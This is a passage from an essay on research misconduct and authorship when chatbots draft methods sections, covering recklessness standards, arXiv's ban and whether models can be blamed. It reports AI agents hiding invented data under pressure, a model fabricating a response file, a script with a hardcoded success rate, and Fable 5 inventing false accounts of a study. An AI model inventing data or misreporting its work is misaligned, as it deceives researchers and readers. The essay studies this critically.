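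Readers need to know about the blinding to validate the assay's finding, too, so one could argue that the false sentence about two raters is fabricated data by Resnik and Hosseini's test. The argument probably fails for the sentence alone, because the borrowed definition concerns recorded material. A forged scoring sheet for the second rater would clearly qualify, but the sentence only implies that such a sheet exists. Resnik and Hosseini also say that citations used to justify a study's methods usually aren't data, which suggests that they wouldn't count the sentence as data either.

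ORI has warned about using AI in data work. An author who has a chatbot generate readings and then writes that they came from an assay has given a false account of a method, which both ORI and NIH treat as possible fabrication or falsification. The same applies to an author who has a model score images and reports that two people scored them. In both cases, the false description conceals where the data came from.

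The researcher in the original example is in a different position because her data are real and the chatbot only wrote about them. If she had removed the kappa but left in the description of two blinded raters, a federal finding would still depend on a broad reading of falsification, under which misdescribing a process counts as manipulating it. ORI's narrow approach to references makes that reading somewhat less likely to succeed.

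### Five versions of the assay paper

Suppose the researcher publishes a false claim from the chatbot's draft, and an investigation later establishes how it got there. The claim is the speed of 4,000 rpm in the fourth version below and the kappa of 0.87 in the others. The kappa is an invented result under every definition, so in those versions only her fault is in doubt.

| What she did | United States | Denmark |
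|---|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot to invent a second rater and a kappa | Intentional and knowing | Intent |
| Noticed the invented kappa and kept it | Knowing | Intent |
| Submitted the draft without reading it | Reckless if she knew the risk; otherwise negligent | Probably gross negligence |
| Checked the draft but missed the speed | Honest error, or negligence at worst | Probably below gross negligence, and perhaps too minor |
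| Relied on a colleague who said the draft was correct | Depends on her reasons for believing him | Depends on her reasons and on the review procedure |

If a researcher plainly asked a chatbot to invent a kappa value, there is little doubt that it was misconduct, especially if the chat survives. Vaguer requests are harder to judge. If she asked the chatbot to "make this publishable", she may have hoped for better prose or for better methods, and a committee would have to look at what she did with the answer.

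Keeping a kappa that she knows is false is hardly better than asking the chatbot to invent one, because she still decides to publish the lie even if she didn't think of it. Edits can prove that she noticed the false claim. If she changed "two raters" to "two independent raters" between drafts, she must have read the sentence, and she knew that only one person had scored the images. Deleting the chatbot's note to check a figure would be similar evidence.

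The third version is the contested one. She may well say that she never read the draft, because anyone who had scored or supervised the images would have seen at once that the kappa was false. That helps her against a finding that she acted knowingly, but it comes close to admitting recklessness. The remaining question is whether she knew that the chatbot might invent things.

Uncertainty about both facts could prevent a finding against her. Suppose a committee thinks it 70% likely that she didn't read the draft and 60% likely that she knew the risk, and treats the two as independent. The chance that both are true is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. A committee that decides each fact separately would find her reckless, because each is more likely than not, while one that considers the allegation as a whole would not, unless it also counted the chance that she had read the draft and knowingly kept the kappa.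 Combining those possibilities is awkward because ORI bars a finding of both recklessness and knowledge, so the committee has to settle on one account of her state of mind.

In the fourth version she compares the draft with her notes, deletes the raters, the kappa and the outlier test, and overlooks the speed because it looks like something she would have written down. She knew the risk and acted on it, so it is hard to call her indifferent. ORI's signs of an honest mistake also favour her: she took reasonable steps, the slip was isolated, and others could easily have made it. If the wrong speed broke open the cells, the error would be more serious, but she would be no more at fault.

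If she finds a second invented figure in her next paper, the same excuse will be weaker, because she will already have seen this chatbot invent a figure to fill this kind of gap.

How much the colleague's assurance in the fifth version helps her depends on his access to the facts. She has a good defence if he ran the centrifuge, but hardly any if he only read the draft and thought it looked fine. She hardly needed his assurance about the kappa, because she already knew there was only one rater.

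The Danish ruling of February 2025 favours researchers who relied on others and on an established review. Riis is stricter about references that come from a colleague, and says an author who doesn't go back to the original source has a problem. His rule is reasonable for books, which anyone can look up. An author can't look up a centrifuge run, so she will sometimes have to take a technician's word for it, but she can at least ask whether he was present for the run.

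### Whether failing to check is reckless

Resnik and Hosseini would count the third version as misconduct. They argue that generative AI is known to hallucinate and to copy text, so anyone who uses its output without checking for fabrication has shown indifference to a known risk, and is reckless. They admit that misconduct findings based on recklessness alone have been rare. They used to think that hallucinated citations weren't misconduct at all, but changed their minds.

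The risk is well known in general. Resnik and Hosseini mention judges who fined lawyers for citing invented cases, and a paper retracted by *PLOS ONE* in which 18 of 76 references were hallucinated. NIH warned its researchers about hallucinated references in May 2026. Few biomedical researchers are likely to have missed all of this by the end of the year.

But the rule concerns what this researcher knew. The fame of the problem is evidence, and often good evidence, that she had heard of it. Under ORI's limit, though, a committee can't find her reckless merely because she ought to have heard. A claim of ignorance is much more plausible from someone who used a chatbot in January 2023 than from someone who used one in December 2026. It is also more plausible from a researcher who had only used a tool that polished her grammar and never added anything.

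Nearly all the publicity about chatbots inventing things has been about references. A researcher can know that chatbots invent books and still honestly believe that one won't invent laboratory steps if she gives it her notes and asks it to use them. This defence has some merit, because some of the strongest models of early 2026 had no outright failures when they turned incomplete notes into procedures. It would be much weaker if she knew that her notes were incomplete. If she remembered that nobody had recorded the speed, for example, and still asked for a full methods section, she had good reason to wonder where the chatbot would get that number.

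The closest precedent is *ORI v. Kreipke* (2018), which did not involve chatbots. An administrative law judge considered false material in Christian Kreipke's grants, articles and posters. According to Spector-Bagdady's *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, the judge reasoned that Kreipke was reckless to "simply assume" that his laboratory's materials were reliable, because he knew when he joined that it was disorganised and kept poor records. A law firm's alert, *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, notes that the judge also addressed the possibility that Kreipke hadn't inserted the false material himself, and says the new definition of recklessness echoes the case.

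Like that laboratory, a chatbot can supply false material that the person publishing it can't detect by looking. If it was reckless to trust the laboratory's output without checking, it seems reckless to trust the chatbot's. But Kreipke knew about a defect in his own laboratory, whereas the assay researcher may know only that chatbots in general make mistakes. Her knowledge of the gaps in her notes narrows that difference, because she can infer that this particular draft is likely to contain something invented.

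The judge in *Kreipke* also used a slightly different definition of recklessness, which was acting "without proper caution despite a known risk for harm". The 2024 rule replaced the lack of proper caution with indifference. Spector-Bagdady thinks it remains to be seen whether this will matter in practice. It could matter to a researcher who skimmed the draft for two minutes, since she arguably didn't show proper caution but wasn't wholly indifferent either.

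Belief in the tool's accuracy raises a related problem for Resnik and Hosseini, who compare a reckless researcher to a reckless driver who doesn't care about the danger. A driver who knows her brakes are faulty is reckless, but one who wrongly believes the garage has repaired them is not, even if she should have tested them. An author who thought the latest model had stopped inventing things would be like the second driver. This excuse will become more believable as models improve, but the claims that matter most still take only seconds to check, as when an author reads a sentence about two raters and remembers that there was one.

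Resnik and Hosseini's conclusion is therefore sound for a researcher who knew that chatbots fill gaps with invented details, knew that her notes had gaps, and submitted the draft unread. It goes too far if it is made a general rule that any unchecked output shows recklessness, because that would bring back the "should have known" standard that ORI excludes. By late 2026 a committee could reasonably infer that most NIH-funded researchers who come before it knew how chatbots fill gaps, unless they offer evidence against it. The committee would still need evidence from the records of the case that the researcher knew her notes had gaps.

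Resnik and Hosseini raise a practical objection to their own position, which is that institutions would be overwhelmed by allegations. They answer that nobody has to audit old papers, and that only references which serve as data would qualify. This answer is less reassuring for methods, because if the law came to treat procedures as data, a large share of papers carelessly drafted with a chatbot would contain a possible case of misconduct. Institutions would then need to pick out the serious cases, which the requirement of a significant departure would let them do.

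In a commentary that Northwestern University (2026) publicised, Hosseini also recommends adding to the definition of misconduct that a person may commit it when using generative AI tools. The National Science Foundation already has similar wording. The change would stop a respondent from blaming the chatbot, but it wouldn't make the third version much easier to decide, because a committee would still have to show what she knew.

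### Standards set in advance

Spector-Bagdady argued in 2025 that the use of generative AI in research needs rules that require certain steps beforehand, like those that protect human subjects. A researcher who skips a required step, such as obtaining informed consent, has broken those rules even if nobody gets hurt. Such rules would avoid much of the difficulty of misconduct cases, in which investigators have to judge a researcher's state of mind after a false statement has been made. Spector-Bagdady's reasons are that unintentional fabrication will probably become more common, and that deliberate fabrication will become harder to prove once anyone can generate a convincing dataset.

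Spector-Bagdady illustrates the shortcomings of the present system with an older dispute. In 1986 Thereza Imanishi-Kari, David Baltimore and colleagues published an immunology paper in *Cell*. Margot O'Toole, a junior biologist in Imanishi-Kari's laboratory, questioned the data, and investigators found records scattered around the laboratory. The paper was retracted in 1991, but the researchers were eventually cleared of misconduct. By Spector-Bagdady's account, their lack of intent cleared them but did nothing for O'Toole, who had spent a year trying to replicate the work, or for others who had built on it.

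Her example of an advance standard is disclosure. If accepted practice is to disclose that AI helped to produce a figure, failing to do so should bring a response even if nobody can prove that the figure is false. Disclosure would be too weak a requirement for methods sections, because the invented speed would stay in the paper. A more useful standard would require authors to match every procedural claim in an AI-assisted draft to a record or to a person who was there. This rule would apply to correct guesses as well as wrong ones, whether or not the speed counts as data.

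The drawback is that institutions would sometimes penalise people whose papers were entirely accurate. Authors might also tick the box without checking anything, as they can with any compliance form. Riis and Morten Rosenmeier, another Copenhagen law professor, see no need for new provisions in the Danish Act, and Riis expects decisions to show gradually where the boundary of misconduct lies. That approach avoids clumsy rules, but researchers could wait a long time to find out what is expected of them, because there were only two Danish AI rulings in 2025 and neither was about a method.

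Modest penalties would make the advance standard easier to defend. A researcher who skipped the check might have to correct the paper and repeat her training, while the charge of misconduct would be reserved for those who knew the method was invented or didn't care whether it was. The standard would also make misconduct easier to prove. A researcher who had signed a statement that chatbots invent laboratory details and that she must check for them could hardly claim afterwards that she didn't know the risk.

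## Why the people who sign the paper answer for it

Few authors have to certify in advance that they checked a chatbot's draft, but all of them put their names on the paper. The argument that inventing a method is wrong, whatever wrote the sentence, depends on the premise that whoever signs a paper asserts its contents. This premise is easy to accept for a single author but less obvious when a paper has six authors, only one of whom was in the laboratory and none of whom wrote the methods section.

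### What authors guarantee

ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, part of the medical editors' recommendations, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to the data, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

The best reason to treat a paper's claims as the signer's own is that she approved them. A researcher who approves the sentence about two blinded raters for publication under her name has made that claim, just as a minister who approves a press release can't later disown it by saying an official wrote it. She also takes the credit if the blinding impresses reviewers. Readers can't tell whether she read the sentence and will take it as her word either way, so if she didn't read it, she has made a claim without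 grounds.

To be accountable under the ICMJE's definition, authors need only agree to make sure that someone properly investigates and resolves any questions about the accuracy or integrity of the work. If a reader questions the centrifuge speed, they can keep that promise even if the speed turns out to be wrong. COPE (2023), a position statement from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, is stricter. It makes authors fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part an AI tool produced, and liable for any breach of publication ethics.

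*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section ICMJE (2026) announced in January of that year, makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of whatever they generate with AI. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025) take the same position for all fields, though they aren't binding.

These texts establish what journals and funders expect, but a philosopher could still ask whether signing a paper commits anyone to its contents. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that it often doesn't. Their examples include Bragg's theory of X-rays and an imaginary scientist, Zahra, who spends months testing a new hypothesis by the best practices of her field. She knows that the existing research is mostly against it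 and doesn't believe she has proved it, but she advocates it in her abstract, and later work refutes it. Dang and Bright think she acted exactly as scientists should. If her signature doesn't commit her even to the paper's main conclusion, it is hard to see why it should commit her to a detail of the methods, such as a centrifuge speed.

But Zahra's reviewers, who were also sceptical of the hypothesis, recommended the paper because they believed she had followed best practices. They could only believe that by trusting her account of the work, as Bragg's readers trusted his account of his experiments. Dang and Bright's argument covers only conclusions, so it is compatible with the narrower premise that whoever signs a paper asserts its account of what the researchers did.

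In a team, most authors can't vouch for the whole account from their own knowledge. The ICMJE expects them to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in the integrity of one another's contributions. A statistician who signs the assay paper vouches for the analysis directly, but for the scoring only on a colleague's word. That is enough if the colleague was there or asked someone who was. If the colleague pasted in the chatbot's sentence without checking it, every author can truthfully say they relied on somebody else, and nobody has any reason to believe there was a second rater.

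### Having to answer and being to blame

Whoever is accountable for a claim must explain it, correct it and bear the sanction if it is false. People can be accountable without being to blame, because blame depends on fault. A shop that sells a faulty kettle has to replace it even though the factory made the mistake. Likewise, authors whose technician misremembered a speed given in the methods owe readers a correction even if nobody did anything very wrong.

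Authors are the right people to hold accountable because readers know their names and they have the notes, files and equipment. Waiting for someone to establish fault would also be a mistake, because an investigation into whether a researcher was reckless may take months, and in the meantime other people will be spinning their cells at the fabricated speed of 4,000 rpm.

In October 2025, a journal published a paper on forty years of fertility decline in Hong Kong. At least 20 of its 61 references appeared not to exist, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025), and the University of Hong Kong had to deal with both accountability and blame. The corresponding author, Paul Yip, said the lead author, his doctoral student, had used AI to help with the references and hadn't verified them. He apologised on behalf of them both but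 denied any breach of academic integrity, saying the paper's content was not fabricated. The journal also defended the data and conclusions, and at first planned only a correction.

In December the university confirmed that AI had generated some of the references and that the student had not disclosed this. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip stepped down as associate dean and left his research committees, and that the student faced the university's disciplinary procedures. The journal retracted the paper at Yip's request. The university's statement mentioned no measures against the other four authors, three of whom worked elsewhere. Yip said the four had given advice and helped with the data analysis.

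Yip thus answered for references he had not compiled. Explaining the problem and requesting the retraction were part of his role as corresponding author, since the ICMJE expects corresponding authors to respond to criticism after publication. Losing an associate deanship looks more like a penalty for fault. There is a reasonable case that he was partly at fault, because he was supervising the student and one of the nonexistent papers was attributed to him, so he could have spotted it without looking anything up. His defence about the content would not help an author who published an invented method, because the method is part of the content.

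### A ghostwriter, an assistant and a statistics program

Authors have always had help from people and tools that aren't on the author list, so one question is which of these a chatbot resembles.

Like the chatbot, a ghostwriter hired to write up the assay from notes was not in the laboratory, so the author has to check either draft against what happened. The ICMJE asks authors to acknowledge people who only helped with the writing, and to report AI writing assistance in the same place. But a competent ghostwriter who found no speed in the notes would normally ask for it. If she made one up, she would share the blame, and an investigator could ask her why she did it. The chatbots in the quiz study by Sadi and colleagues usually answered incomplete questions without asking for what was missing. An author used to human writers may therefore take a draft without queries as a sign that her notes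 were complete.

If the author asks the research assistant who ran the centrifuge how he knows its speed, he may remember the run, find the saved program, or admit that he isn't sure. If she asks the chatbot, it will generate an answer from the same incomplete notes, so its answer can't confirm the speed. But a researcher who gives an untrained assistant a job and never checks the result is partly to blame for his mistakes, and she is also partly to blame for a chatbot's mistakes if she gives it incomplete notes knowing that it fills gaps.

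Researchers have better reason to trust a statistics program than a chatbot, which weakens the most useful comparison for an author who wants an excuse. Researchers seldom inspect the code that calculates their standard deviations. If it has a bug, they have to correct the paper, but few people would blame them, because the program applies a documented calculation to the data, gives the same answer every time, and has had thousands of users who would probably have noticed an error. A decent program also returns an error message if someone runs Grubbs' test on an empty file, whereas a chatbot that finds no outlier rule in the notes may make one up.

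Two authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references for a commentary in the journal *PNAS*, according to *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), a Chinese article by 李 and 梅 (2026). A PubMed ID is a number that identifies one paper in a database. Ordinary reference software converts the ID by looking it up, and the authors seem to have treated the chatbot as if it did the same. They submitted Copilot's output without checking it, and most of the dozen or so references don't appear in public databases. They had also used AI to make a figure, which the journal's policy forbids. *PNAS* retracted the commentary on July 6, 2026, about nine months after publishing it.

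If the IDs were correct, the authors had chosen real papers and the tool replaced them with nonexistent ones. This could happen without anyone intending a false citation, but the authors already had the IDs and could have checked the list in a few minutes. The case involved no experiment, so it is only an analogy for what happens when a researcher pastes in real notes and gets back a procedure that isn't in them.

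Language models may become so reliable at some narrow tasks, such as converting units, that checking every result would be as pointless as recalculating a standard deviation by hand. Drafting a methods section from incomplete notes can't be one of them, because even a perfect model could not report a speed that nobody gave it.

### What a co-author should have noticed

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has a strict rule for joint work: an author must have verified every claim, number and proof in the paper, and run any code that a co-author wrote. The rule works well for proofs and code, which a second person can work through again. It is harder to apply to how images were scored last March, because a co-author can only ask about it. It also becomes absurd for very large groups. If 3,000 authors each spent two days verifying one paper, that would take about 27 years of one person's working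 time.

*Ten simple rules for collaboratively writing a multi-authored paper* is more lenient. It makes authors responsible for the correctness of their own data and analyses, but asks them to check the rest only "as best you can". Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, argue that it is unreasonable to hold every author of a fraudulent paper morally responsible for all of it. They would rather specify what each role involves and which situations should prompt someone to act. Their view is compatible with the ICMJE's wording, since a co-author can have a duty to help find out what went wrong without being guilty of it.

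Suppose the assay paper has three authors. The researcher drafted it with the chatbot, the head of her laboratory assigned one person to score the images, and a statistician at another university received the readings and scores by email and analysed them.

| Invented claim | Researcher | Head of the laboratory | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blinded raters | Knows it is false | Knows it is false | Should wonder why he received only one set of scores |
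| Kappa of 0.87 | Knows there was only one rater | Knows there was only one rater | Knows he had nothing to calculate it from |
| Grubbs' test | Can ask the statistician | Can ask the statistician | Knows he didn't run it |
| 4,000 rpm | Can see that her notes give no speed | Can ask for the record | Has no particular reason to doubt it |

If the authors had read the draft with some attention, at least one of them would have caught each of the first three claims. The statistician deserves some blame if he missed the outlier test and almost none if he missed the speed, but all three authors owe readers a correction in either case.

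Not all guidelines would treat the three authors alike. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams*, distinguish guidelines that make all authors jointly accountable from those that limit each author's accountability to their own contribution or make one author the guarantor. In 80 ORI investigations involving 184 publications, they found that an author's position in the list correlated with responsibility for the misconduct. The pattern was stronger in Chinese medical papers. *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution* estimates that first authors were about 55 percentage points more likely than the remaining authors to be responsible, corresponding authors about 50, and second authors only 4.

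These figures partly reflect whom investigators choose to look at, but they still suggest that a single guarantor would often be someone close to the fault. However, the statistician would then have less reason to read the sentence about outliers, and he is the author best placed to see that it is false.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, holds authors jointly accountable. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, pointed out that each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, whatever generated it. arXiv still allows authors to use AI tools, according to Research Information. In a 2023 post, *What should it mean to be an author of a scientific paper?*, the blogger telescoper had already urged scientists to remember that each author is responsible for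 the whole paper, and added that an author should at the very least have read it.

Dietterich clarified the penalty. Authors are banned for one year, and after that a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv will require peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases", typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

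The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output. Dietterich's examples, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover offer to revise a summary. Another is a note that the data in a table are illustrative and that the authors should fill in the real numbers from their experiments, so an author who leaves it in has published invented data.

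Dietterich argued that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is persuasive for a leftover note, because anyone who had read the page would have deleted it. It is less persuasive for references, since the *PNAS* authors may have read their text carefully and never looked at the reference list. Genuine references aren't much reassurance either, as the papers in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* showed. The rule makes authors responsible for invented methods but will seldom detect them. The assay draft, for example, would get past arXiv, because a moderator who has never seen the laboratory can't know that the second rater doesn't exist.

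Many people will object that the rule is unfair to specialists. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed, so a statistician could be barred from posting for a year because a colleague left a chatbot's remark in the introduction. A member of a collaboration with thousands of authors would not run this risk. Sigurðsson says that arXiv would leave it to the collaboration to identify whoever posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction.

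The members of a large collaboration sign their papers too, so the difference must be practical. Small teams can often work out who wrote a passage as well, and the ICMJE expects them to know who is responsible for what. One could let them name the person, but senior authors might then be tempted to name the student. The objection is also weakened because noticing the things that trigger a ban takes no special expertise. The statistician can recognise a chatbot's leftover remark in any section, and one author could look up all 61 references in the Hong Kong paper in about an hour, at a minute each. Banning the statistician for an invented centrifuge speed would be much harder to defend.

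Enforcement is a bigger problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and respond to appeals. If they pursue only a few, Richardson says, authors will have little incentive to change. Journal authors are also accountable in principle, but hardly any have had to answer for fabricated references. 李 and 梅 report that an audit in *The Lancet* found such references in 2,810 biomedical papers, 98.4% of which had not been retracted or corrected when the audit came out.

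Selective enforcement may also be unfair. In a comment on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), Minas Karamanis predicted that a well-known professor would get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less-connected institution would get the ban. The blog's author agreed that enforcement would be uneven, but thought the rule would be hard to trigger by accident because it targets leftover remarks and not writing style. That is a good answer to the worry that AI detectors will wrongly flag non-native speakers, but it doesn't address Karamanis's concern about unequal treatment. Rieck, in *Scholarship in the Age of AI*, likewise supports the spirit of the rule but worries about due process. arXiv could help settle the matter by publishing how many authors it bans and at what career stage.

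### When an agent did the whole study

Telescoper's minimum requirement, that an author has read the paper, made sense when at least one author must have done the work. A researcher can now give an AI research agent a question and get back a finished paper. If she reads it carefully and signs it, she may well meet the ICMJE's conditions. She contributed to the conception of the work by choosing the question, and she can review the text critically, approve it and agree to answer for it.

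Someone who signs a paper after only reading the AI's draft has no more reason to believe the methods section than her readers do. Careful reading might reveal a contradiction or an implausible number, but it would not reveal that the evaluation script had a success rate written into it, as in one of the papers that Chen and colleagues checked. The head of a laboratory may also sign papers about experiments he never saw, but he can question the students who ran them, and they usually sign too.

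Unlike her readers, the scientist who signs the paper can open the agent's code and logs. If she compares them with the methods section, or asks a competent colleague to do it, she has grounds to vouch for that section, and her signature means roughly what signatures have always meant. If she doesn't, she can honestly promise only to investigate when somebody complains. That promise is worth something if she keeps the files and can understand them, but readers expect much more from a methods section.

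She should then state in the paper that no person has checked the agent's account against its records. Many journals would probably refuse a paper with that statement. A general note that AI helped with the study would be no more use here than it is for a chatbot's draft. The lack of a check would matter little to readers if the paper contained a mathematical proof they could check by computer, but for an assay they would have only the agent's account of what happened.

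## What responsibility falls on the model and its developer

The authors answer for an invented method because they signed the paper. But if a chatbot made up the two blinded raters, many people will feel that the chatbot or the company that built it shares the blame.

Whether the model is responsible involves three questions: whether it caused the false statement, whether it did wrong, and whether anyone can hold it to account. The answers can differ. A broken thermometer may cause a false reading in a paper, but it does nothing wrong and can't explain itself. A small child who scribbles over a laboratory notebook may do something wrong, but the parents have to answer for it.

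In the assay example, the model was plainly a cause because it wrote the sentence about the raters, and the researcher was also a cause because they then published it. A speeding driver and a cyclist without lights can both cause the same collision, so showing that the problem began with the model doesn't settle who is at fault.

### The usual conditions for blame

Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly held that people deserve blame for an act only if they controlled it and knew what they were doing. Many add that the person must be able to respond to reasons, an idea John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in a 1998 book on moral responsibility. To be held accountable, a person must also be able to explain the act and bear a penalty for it.

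The chatbot had some control over the draft, since it could have left the centrifuge speed blank. But it couldn't check the actual speed, because it had no access to the laboratory or the machine's saved program. Upbringing and circumstances shape people's choices, and most philosophers don't conclude from this that people have no control over them. By the same reasoning, the chatbot may have had some control over its wording even though its training, the prompt and a random choice among likely words fixed the output. An AI research agent that can reread its own code and logs before describing them has much more control than a chatbot with a page of notes.

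The important thing for the chatbot to know was that the notes don't give a speed. It had the notes, and a current model would probably answer correctly if asked whether they mention one. It is harder to tell whether a model uses this knowledge while writing. Some evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which asked six models questions about a folder of financial documents and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers, although 17% were wrong. Claude Fable 5 did better. With irrelevant documents added, 89% of the answers it rated at 90 or more were right, compared with 65% of those it rated in the 80s and one of the six it rated below 60. The grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong, so these percentages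 are rough. They suggest that some models can partly tell when their answers may be wrong, and that others can't or don't show it.

Models respond to instructions. When Yang and colleagues stopped forbidding their agents to report failure, the agents concealed invented data much less often. A person who lies only when the boss refuses to hear excuses is also responding to reasons, though not good ones. Whether a model can be blamed depends mainly on whether it can respond to the reason against inventing a method, which is that readers will rely on it. One could test this by giving a model the same missing detail in a throwaway example and in a procedure where a wrong speed would ruin the cells. If the model left the gap open only when somebody could get hurt, across many kinds of harm, it would seem to respond to the reason itself, though it might only have learned which kinds of text are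 usually cautious.

A chatbot most clearly fails the last condition. It can generate an explanation of the invented speed on request, but a retraction has no consequences for it. Sánchez, writing about analysts and officers who sign reports that a model helped write, points out that the person who signs faces court-martial or enforcement action, while the model does not. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but this is more like repairing a machine than punishing someone.

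The law holds companies to account even though they aren't people. A company, unlike a model, has money, officers who must answer questions, and a reputation that it tries to protect. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rules for its models, listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Someone could set up an insurance fund in a model's name, but the developer or its customers would pay for it, so they would bear the penalty.

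At present a model can't be accountable, even if it has some control and something like knowledge. Philosophers can accept this without settling whether a model ever does wrong.

### Whether the model lied

On the usual definition, a person lies by stating something she believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Even if the model can have beliefs, the centrifuge speed it invented is not a lie about the centrifuge, because the speed may well be right and nothing in the notes gave the model a reason to think it was wrong.

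In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that output like this is better called bullshit, a term they took from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. The term fits the centrifuge speed, which would be unfounded even if it turned out to be correct.

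Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker means to mislead people about what he is doing, from soft bullshit, where he is merely indifferent to the truth. They are sure only that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, because claiming that it produces the hard kind requires a controversial view about whether a program can intend anything. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. That is a fair point against calling the model a bullshitter, since a thermometer also lacks concern for the truth and isn't one. The objection matters less if the term describes the text, which readers may believe even though it isn't based on what happened.

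Hicks, Humphries and Slater also suggest that the bullshitter may be the person using the program, who wants readers to believe the output and doesn't care whether it is true. That description fits a researcher who submits the draft without reading it. It also comes close to recklessness in the American rule, which depends on indifference.

The account fits less well when an agent has evidence of the gap in its own records and hides it, as Qwen did when it made up a response file, complete with a message ID, for a model it couldn't reach. Pure indifference to the truth also doesn't easily explain how often agents admitted inventing data. Once Yang and colleagues stopped forbidding them to report failure, agents disclosed the invented data in all but two of the runs that had any. To do that, something in an agent's processing must distinguish invented data from real data. The same agents probably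 had that information in the 13 runs under pressure in which they disclosed nothing.

Those silent runs look more like lying than bullshit. But calling them lies in the full sense would also require evidence that the agents intended to create a false belief, and the runs don't provide it. Imitation could explain even the message ID, because reports of successful runs usually contain one. De Winter and Kosolosky's term "deceptive" is safer because it covers both the hidden gaps and the centrifuge speed, and can be used without settling what a model intends.

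The chatbot wrote "we centrifuged the samples at 4,000 rpm" in the researcher's voice, as a speechwriter would, so it was not claiming to have used a centrifuge. But she had asked it to write up her notes, and by returning a finished section without comment, it implied that the content came from them. She is therefore the first person deceived, and she may pass the deception on to her readers.

### "The fabrications were mine"

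On September 3, 2026, Sánchez used Fable 5 to help prepare his paper about these models. Over about an hour, it produced accurate tables from his result files, but also three false or unsupported accounts of the study. It wrongly described one of his scripts as the generator of the study's hardest questions, and wrongly stated that the paper had no test of such questions. It also analyzed how hostile reviewers might attack the paper, relying on an account of the tested models that it had not checked.

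If Sánchez had copied the description of the script into his methods section, he would have published a fabricated method. Instead, he noticed inconsistencies, challenged them, and checked the source documents. Fable 5 then admitted in full that the fabrications were its own, though the tables were real.

Sánchez reports this single case himself, and it supports his own argument that every claim needs a traceable link to evidence. He has kept the transcript out of the public data deposit but offers it to reviewers. His account is still a detailed record of a model inventing facts about a study and then writing as if it accepted the blame.

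Accepting responsibility involves more than saying so. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people take responsibility partly by coming to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as the source of what they did and as fair targets of other people's reactions. The admission correctly lists what was false, but it also gives a motive, that Fable 5 made the statements up to sound complete, and rules out errors of memory. The model generated this explanation 51 minutes after the first false claim, and nothing in the record shows that it had access to whatever process produced that claim. People often misjudge their own motives too, so this alone wouldn't keep the admission from counting as accepting responsibility.

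A more serious doubt is that the model begins its admission by telling Sánchez he is right. If it would also confess to inventing a true statement when a user insisted, its confessions would be poor evidence of anything. Someone could test this by challenging the accurate tables as firmly as the false claims. The wording is also roughly what the developer wants. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character and conduct it hopes to train into its Claude models, including taking ownership of mistakes. An airline's staff may apologise for a delay in words the company taught them, and the apology can be accurate and useful even though the staff don't bear the cost of the delay.

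The admission had no consequences for Fable 5. Sánchez had to find out which other claims were unreliable, and he takes responsibility for the final manuscript. His evidence folder includes a memory file whose name amounts to a reminder to read the document before describing the design. Such a file might prevent a repeat in his later sessions, but it would not help anyone else who uses the model. Fable 5 therefore made a good correction but did not accept responsibility as an author does.

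### Why journals refuse models as authors

Journals don't list AI models as authors, mainly because a model can't take responsibility for the submitted work. COPE holds this position and adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, because it isn't a legal entity. This argument applies regardless of how much the tool contributed.

Two papers from 2026 show how much a model can contribute. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) credits several models with reviewing, statistical checking and drafting. He acknowledges them as "full research participants" but is the sole author and remains accountable for every claim. For *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a Fable 5 session led the analysis and wrote much of the text. A separate Fable 5 session then audited the work and showed that its central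 claim was false. The published paper contains the corrected analysis, and its human author takes full responsibility for the contents.

In the audit, a model found and explained an error, which is part of what accountability is for. But the session that made the error didn't answer for it. The human author decided how to proceed, and readers who find another mistake will have to write to that person.

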